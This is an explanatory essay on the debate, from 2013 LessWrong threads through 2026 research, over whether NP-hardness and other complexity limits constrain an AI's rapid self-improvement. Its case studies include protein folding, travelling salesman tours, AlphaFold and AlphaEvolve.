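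Yudkowsky announced *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on LessWrong in the post *New report*, and the dispute over NP-hardness followed in the comments on 30 April and 1 May 2013. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan wrote that the discussion needed more about computational complexity. He said he would be surprised if P versus NP had no strong bearing on how fast an AI could improve, and he understood protein folding to be NP-complete. Yudkowsky replied that protein folding "cannot be NP-hard", because the physical universe is not known to solve NP-hard problems and folding involves no new physics.

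The two claims concern different problems. According to a paper that a commenter linked to, the most widely studied model of protein folding in 1998 was NP-complete. The task in such models is to find the chain's lowest-energy arrangement. Real proteins don't have to find it. Yudkowsky made this point himself and compared proteins with soap bubbles.

Shulman gave the background to the comparison. Two academics had argued that P = NP on the grounds that soap film stretched between pegs settles into the shortest network joining them, and finding that network is an NP-hard problem. Aaronson had reported the obvious objection that the film can settle into a network that is shorter than similar ones but not the shortest, as a rock can rest in a mountain crevice without reaching the valley. Proteins can also settle into the wrong shape. One commenter mentioned prion diseases, in which proteins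 fold abnormally. Another worked in a laboratory that had altered a gene so that cells built its protein unusually fast. The order of amino acids was the same, but parts of the chain that normally fold separately interfered with each other, and the protein did not work.

So a proof that finding the lowest energy is NP-hard would not make real protein folding mysterious. But Yudkowsky went much further, writing that nothing that had physically happened on Earth, including evolution and human thought, could have been NP-hard.

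Tyrrell_McAllister could not find a reading on which this claim was both meaningful and true. Taken literally, it is trivial, because "NP-hard" applies only to whole problems and so no single event is NP-hard. If it means that nobody has ever solved an instance of an NP-hard problem, it is false. Luke_A_Somers pointed out that he could solve the travelling salesman problem for four stops in his head, and Yudkowsky replied "Conceded."

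The concession should have been larger, because instances with far more than four stops can also be solved. A commenter called asr observed that computers routinely solve hard instances exactly, as long as they are not too large, and need no new physics to do so. Other instances may take months or centuries, which is neither trivial nor impossible. The exact solution for 85,900 cities that Gwern cites was also computed in the physical world, although it was surely not a worst-case instance. asr also explained that the speed at which proteins fold cannot by itself show that folding is an easy problem, because Yudkowsky's original argument would also need to establish how the time grows as the chains get longer.

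Yudkowsky's appeal to physics also depends on a conjecture. Quantum computers can efficiently simulate ordinary quantum processes, so his argument holds only if even they can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. JoshuaZ had been less sure of this than of P ≠ NP.

### The exchange with JoshuaZ

Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. New useful proteins tend to arise through point mutations, which change a single unit of the sequence, so he concluded that finding them could not be NP-complete. JoshuaZ answered that this did not follow, since the search might be slow and inefficient. Yudkowsky replied that in that case evolution wouldn't happen.

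Yudkowsky imagined a sequence of 20,000 units in which changing one unit gives something useful. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each position has 19 alternatives, and there are 19 × 20,000 = 380,000 variants. If a search through 380,000 cases finds something, he said, the problem wasn't NP-hard. He later noticed that he had started with DNA bases, of which there are four kinds, so the correct figures were 3 alternatives per position and 60,000 variants.

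The correction doesn't affect JoshuaZ's objection, which was that NP-hard problems have easy instances. His examples were the travelling salesman problem with two cities and SAT with two or three variables. When the discussion turned to the size of such instances, he added that a standard trick called padding can make large instances easy too. For example, padding could add meaningless symbols to each SAT formula until its length is cubed. The padded problem is still NP-hard, because padding a formula takes only polynomial time. But an input a million symbols long now contains a formula of only 100 symbols, which a computer can solve at once. JoshuaZ allowed that natural problems might never behave like this, but said that would be a different claim from Yudkowsky's.

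JoshuaZ was right about the logic, because a short search can find one improvement even in a problem that is hard as a whole. Another commenter pointed out that evolutionary algorithms can improve a travelling salesman's route by making small random changes, even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard.

Shulman had a better version of the argument from evolution. JoshuaZ had said that evolution is very slow, and Shulman replied that it is not slow on an exponential scale, since it has produced millions of proteins with hundreds or thousands of amino acids in a few billion years. A rough calculation supports him. There are about 10^130 possible chains of just 100 amino acids. In his report, Yudkowsky cited an estimate that natural selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before producing humans. Even if every one of them had tested thousands of new proteins, evolution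 would have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible chains, so useful proteins must be common enough, or close enough to one another, for a blind search to find them.

Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion when a commenter suggested that folding might, at worst, behave like a secure hash, a function whose output changes completely with the smallest change to its input. If it did, a point mutation could never make a protein slightly better. Since point mutations do this, the search space must have a great deal of regularity.

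This argument holds despite the misuse of "NP-hard". Evolution and human brains got as far as they did without solving large, hard instances exactly, so an AI can presumably get at least that far without solving them either. The argument is a stronger form of cousin_it's point from 2010 because it provides evidence that the instances in one important field are regular.

### Designing new proteins

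Regularity near existing proteins may not extend to very different ones. Shulman accepted that continued success showed there were more useful proteins similar to the existing ones, but was weaker evidence about very different ones. An AI trying to build molecular factories might have to search among proteins less like those that exist.

A commenter called Kindly was willing to agree that nothing that has happened so far was computationally hard to predict from its starting conditions, but said the reverse task, finding starting conditions that lead to a desired result, could be much harder. Evolution has no target and keeps whatever works, whereas an engineer wants a molecule that does a particular job. If a computer can quickly check whether a given sequence does that job, P = NP would make the search easy, as it would Christiano's search for programs. This is the strongest reason in the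 thread to think that complexity theory matters to Yudkowsky's scenario.

Yudkowsky had asked why "Ribosomes 2.0" should require solving NP-hard problems when nature had designed ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, without solving any hard cases. One answer is that an engineer may have stricter requirements than nature. But engineers can also choose which problem to solve. A commenter suggested that an AI could modify existing proteins, or pick designs that fold so readily that even a poor simulation would predict them correctly. This is a good reply to Kindly, since a worst-case result doesn't constrain a designer who can avoid the worst cases.

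It still leaves open how long the design would take. One commenter estimated that designing nanotechnology with existing methods, on computers from twenty years in the future, would take anywhere from days to twenty years of computing time. He then assumed that better algorithms would be a million times faster, as he thought they had been in chess, and his middle estimate fell from two years to ten minutes. Almost all the difference between a slow and a fast takeoff therefore came from a guess about how much software could improve, which JoshuaZ had been disputing since 2010.

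### Nothing beyond N = 20

Yuan was not satisfied with a reply about proteins alone. He did not see why the default should be that an AI never needs to solve an NP-hard problem, with the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. He took Yudkowsky to be making two claims, that every problem on the way to an intelligence explosion is easy in principle, though hard in practice, and that the instances are small enough for asymptotic results not to matter. He said both needed justification.

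Yudkowsky answered that he took P ≠ NP as a background assumption. In his model of an intelligence explosion, nobody tries to do anything NP-hard, except "in the trivial sense of doing it for N=20 or something". He expected a FOOM even with P ≠ NP, and thought P = NP would not change much. In 2010, JoshuaZ and Christiano had both thought a practical method for solving NP-complete problems would change a great deal.

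For 20 cities, an exact method that takes 2^20 steps, or about a million, finishes in a thousandth of a second at a billion steps a second. But an AI that designs processors will meet much larger instances. Laying out a chip like the one in Yudkowsky's report, which has more than two billion transistors, involves NP-hard problems far beyond N = 20. Engineers manage by using heuristics and accepting a layout that is good enough. Yudkowsky's statement is therefore plausible only if it is about exact solutions, and if near-optimal answers are enough for an AI to keep improving quickly. Roy had argued something similar in 2011. Yudkowsky gave no argument for it, and Yuan's request for one went unanswered.

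## From 2014 to 2026: Gwern's essay and what became of the disputed problems

Yuan had asked why an AI should never need to solve a large NP-hard problem. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern argued instead that an AI could face such problems constantly and still change the world. He was answering Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist who had used complexity theory to argue against FOOM in two blog posts, and Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. The essay does not mention JoshuaZ, although Gwern had questioned him about linear programming in 2010.

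Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow with the square of its intelligence. He wrote that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that the AI could do better by copying itself. A LessWrong commenter also noticed that Naam had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied, so the successor would be about 40% more intelligent than the AI.

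Even with the slip corrected, Naam's model does not produce an intelligence explosion. If a team of intelligence 1 needs one round of work to build an AI of intelligence 2, and each AI also gets one round, the successors have intelligence 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, never reaching 4. Gwern replied that nothing restricts the AI to a fixed amount of computation. An AI of intelligence 4 that works for four rounds can build one of intelligence 8, which can build one of intelligence 16 in eight more rounds. This removes the ceiling, but each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Under these assumptions, runaway growth needs more and more hardware, which is close to what JoshuaZ had said in 2011. Nobody knows whether the difficulty really grows with the square of the intelligence being built.

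### From hard problems to power

Gwern set out the complexity argument as a series of premises and thought each one was doubtful or false. In this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard, and agents can solve only small instances of hard tasks. The best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger instances than its rivals, so it earns only slightly more and gains little in the long run.

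Against the early links, Gwern mostly gave better examples of points JoshuaZ had already heard. In automated planning, programmers turn a planning task into a huge SAT formula. Gwern quoted a 2012 paper in which a planner handled a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds without having to undo a guess, though a random formula with a thousand variables can be far harder. He also generalised the 2013 suggestion that a designer can choose proteins that fold easily. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines on the floor, and a self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver.

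The earlier threads had said much less about the later links, which connect solving problems with gaining power. On these links, Gwern added that small advantages can bring large rewards and accumulate, and that an AI can copy itself even if its algorithms are no better than a person's.

Small advantages can have large effects. A player with a 60% chance of winning each game has about a 98% chance of winning a best-of-101 match, and a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a great deal by removing the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes. So an AI could be dangerous even if its answers are only slightly better than people's. Self-improvement, however, depends on the size of the gain rather than on beating a rival, so a chip with 2% less wiring makes designing the next chip only a little faster.

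Copying is a more serious problem for the complexity argument. A world-class Go player needs more than fifteen years of training, whereas anyone with the files can copy AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, to another computer. Gwern asked whether the world would stay much the same if people could run millions of human-level minds on phones. It surely would not, even if none of those minds had a better method for any NP-hard problem. But the copies still need hardware, and JoshuaZ had already accepted that an AI controlling much of the world's hardware would quickly become powerful.

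Myhrvold argued that hard mathematics would always leave work for people. Gwern noticed that Myhrvold also cited superhuman programs for chess and Go, games that are computationally hard in the same way. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, in 2016. That win supports the reply JoshuaZ misunderstood in 2010, that a player only has to beat its opponent.

### Replies to the essay

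On Reddit, lazygraduatestudent, who studied complexity theory, accepted most of the standard objections but thought Gwern had gone too far. They argued that many problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and that predicting chaotic systems may be one of them. An AI might beat every human at Go and still be unable to tell who should win from a random position, even with a computer the size of the galaxy.

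lazygraduatestudent also made a point very like JoshuaZ's. If people take 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, that AI might need 100 years to make its own design twice as good, even with much more computing power. In his reply, Gwern disputed a neighbouring claim, that building such an AI could take centuries, but passed over this one.

Gwern and lazygraduatestudent argued at length about encryption. lazygraduatestudent thought that people with simple, dedicated machines could keep their messages secret even from a superintelligence. Gwern answered that spies usually bypass the encryption by hacking the computer at one end. An AI unable to guess a key might send a drone to pick up the signals a keyboard gives off. lazygraduatestudent replied that an AI that needs physical access is not omnipotent, and that people know how to guard against such access. Both were right,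 but neither point settles how fast an AI could improve.

A LessWrong user who later shared Gwern's essay made a much stronger claim, that a problem's complexity class is "approximately zero evidence" for any conclusion people draw from it. A commenter objected that the known bound for sorting a list is good evidence that sorting is easy, and that complexity theory also gives good evidence that simulating quantum mechanics on ordinary computers is hard. The user then withdrew the strong version. Another LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mainly concern exact and fully general methods. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* takes a more moderate view, arguing that a good-enough answer is often quick to find but that the work can grow exponentially as the standard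 rises.

The complexity-based view still has defenders. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a recent essay on the blog of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that hard problems constrain any intelligence and that engineers could deliberately build such constraints, as cryptographers do. The essay lists familiar NP-complete problems but no large instance that an AI would have to solve exactly to improve itself. JoshuaZ does not seem to have returned to the argument in public since 2013.

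### Protein folding

The LessWrong user who shared Gwern's essay also cited protein folding as a case where a prediction had failed. People had expected little progress because the problem was NP-hard, but DeepMind later released predicted shapes for 200 million proteins.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main prediction contest in 2020. It is a neural network trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. It also compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. It does not search for the arrangement with the lowest energy, the task that theorists proved NP-hard in simplified models.

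The theorem covers every possible chain, including chains that no organism makes. AlphaFold gives a good guess, with no guarantee, for chains that evolution kept partly because they fold reliably. It is usually less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. So the theorem is still true, but it was a poor guide to whether biologists would get useful predictions. Yudkowsky's conclusion in 2013 was right even though he misused the term "NP-hard". cousin_it's point about regular instances also fits this case well.

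Kindly's worry was about design, where an engineer starts with a job and looks for a protein to do it. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington introduced RFdiffusion, which generates new proteins much as other programs generate images. When the laboratory tested designs meant to bind to particular proteins, about a fifth worked. This counts against Kindly's worry for that type of job, but binding to a protein is a much simpler job than building the molecular factories in Yudkowsky's scenario.

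AlphaFold gives less support to the idea of a FOOM within hours. Training it took less than two weeks, but it used protein structures that biologists had spent half a century collecting.

### Tours, schedules and chips

In 1954 three mathematicians found a tour of 49 American cities and proved that it was the shortest. In 2006 a team did the same for the 85,900-city instance that Gwern mentions, in which the "cities" were points on a computer chip. It remains the largest instance in the standard test library. JoshuaZ's critics were right that real instances can be much easier than the worst case, but solving this one still took the equivalent of 136 years on one processor.

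For bigger instances, mathematicians can get very close to the shortest tour. Gwern notes that by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. That tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, so the shortest one would save at most about 3,600 kilometres. Roy could have used this as an example of a near-optimal solution to a hard problem. But it also supports JoshuaZ's belief in diminishing returns, since even a superintelligence could hardly shorten the tour.

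Google has since applied AI to the computing systems that AI runs on. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the model builds on the best ones. One heuristic it produced helps to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. This is an NP-hard packing problem in which a machine can run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free. Google reported that the heuristic recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

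AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. Making the kernel 23% faster cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. In 2010, JoshuaZ's opponent on algorithms had used the same 5% figure to explain why a huge speedup of one step may not matter much.

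An AI had therefore improved the process that trains its successors, as FOOM requires, but by very little. For Yudkowsky's k to reach 1 through this route alone, a 1% saving would have to lead to another 1% saving in the next round, and there is no sign of that in Google's results. Engineers had already tuned these systems for years, so one would expect JoshuaZ's argument to be strongest here.

### Routines close to their limits

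JoshuaZ's claim about basic routines has held up well for multiplication. In 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which specialists generally believe is the best possible. Their method improves on the earlier bounds by only a slowly growing factor. As first described, it applies only to numbers so long that their digit count is itself a number with about 10^38 digits.

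Matrix multiplication, which has the same growth rate as computing determinants, still has room for improvement in theory. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) puts the lowest possible exponent of n at 2. *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the current record as about 2.3713 and notes that nobody has ruled out 2. The record in 1990 was about 2.3755. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the improvement since then would save less than 4% of the steps, even if constant factors did not matter.

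Constant factors matter a great deal in practice. Gwern describes a test by the computer scientist Donald Knuth of four ways to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points. Knuth expected a newer method to be fastest because it examined much of the data only half as often, but it took two to three times as long as a much older one, mainly because of a large constant factor and partly because it made poor use of the processor's fast memory. Computer scientists use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods that are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice.

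In 2018 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song cut the time for solving a linear program with n variables from about n^2.5 to roughly that of matrix multiplication. But many engineers still rely on the simplex method, which dates from the 1940s. It treats the possible solutions as a many-sided solid and moves along the edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best one. Kafer (2025), in *Solving 0/1 Linear Programs in Strongly Polynomial Time with Simplex*, noted that nobody knew whether the simplex method always runs in polynomial time. Other methods he mentioned do, but only in the weak sense that their number of steps also depends on how many digits the data have. Huiberts (2026), in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, describes the simplex method as much faster than theory can explain. Huiberts's team has proved new guarantees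 on its running time, using assumptions taken from the user manuals of real software.

JoshuaZ had named linear programming as a field with little left to find, but the 2018 result shows that the growth rate of its algorithms' running time could still be improved. It does not show that solvers run faster in practice, since existing ones were already quick, for reasons theorists are still working out.

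### AI software and the P versus NP question

All of these problems had precise definitions long before 2010. The methods for training and running AI models are much newer, and they have improved by far more than a few percent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the same performance takes about a third as much computation after a year.

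Tyler's "central problem" of induction has seen some of the largest gains. In 2023 a DeepMind team found that a language model could compress a large sample of Wikipedia to about 8% of its original size. The 2011 Hutter Prize champion had compressed a smaller sample to about 16%, and Tyler had guessed that perfect compression would be only 25% better than that. The comparison favors the language model, because the 8% excludes the size of the model, which had probably seen Wikipedia in training. When the team included the model, the total was far larger than the original text. Even so, Tyler seems to have been right that there was a lot of room for improvement.

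This is better evidence against a low limit on software improvement than anything the commenters had in 2011. But a doubling of efficiency every eight months is only about 2% a week, and JoshuaZ's doubts were about rapid improvement over hours or weeks. The companies involved also employed thousands of researchers and kept buying more chips, so the figures cannot show how quickly one AI would improve by itself on the hardware it already had.

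P versus NP is still open, as Pebblebed's essay acknowledges. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm part of what JoshuaZ assumed, but it would probably not change Christiano's or Yudkowsky's mind, because both already assumed this and still thought a FOOM was possible.
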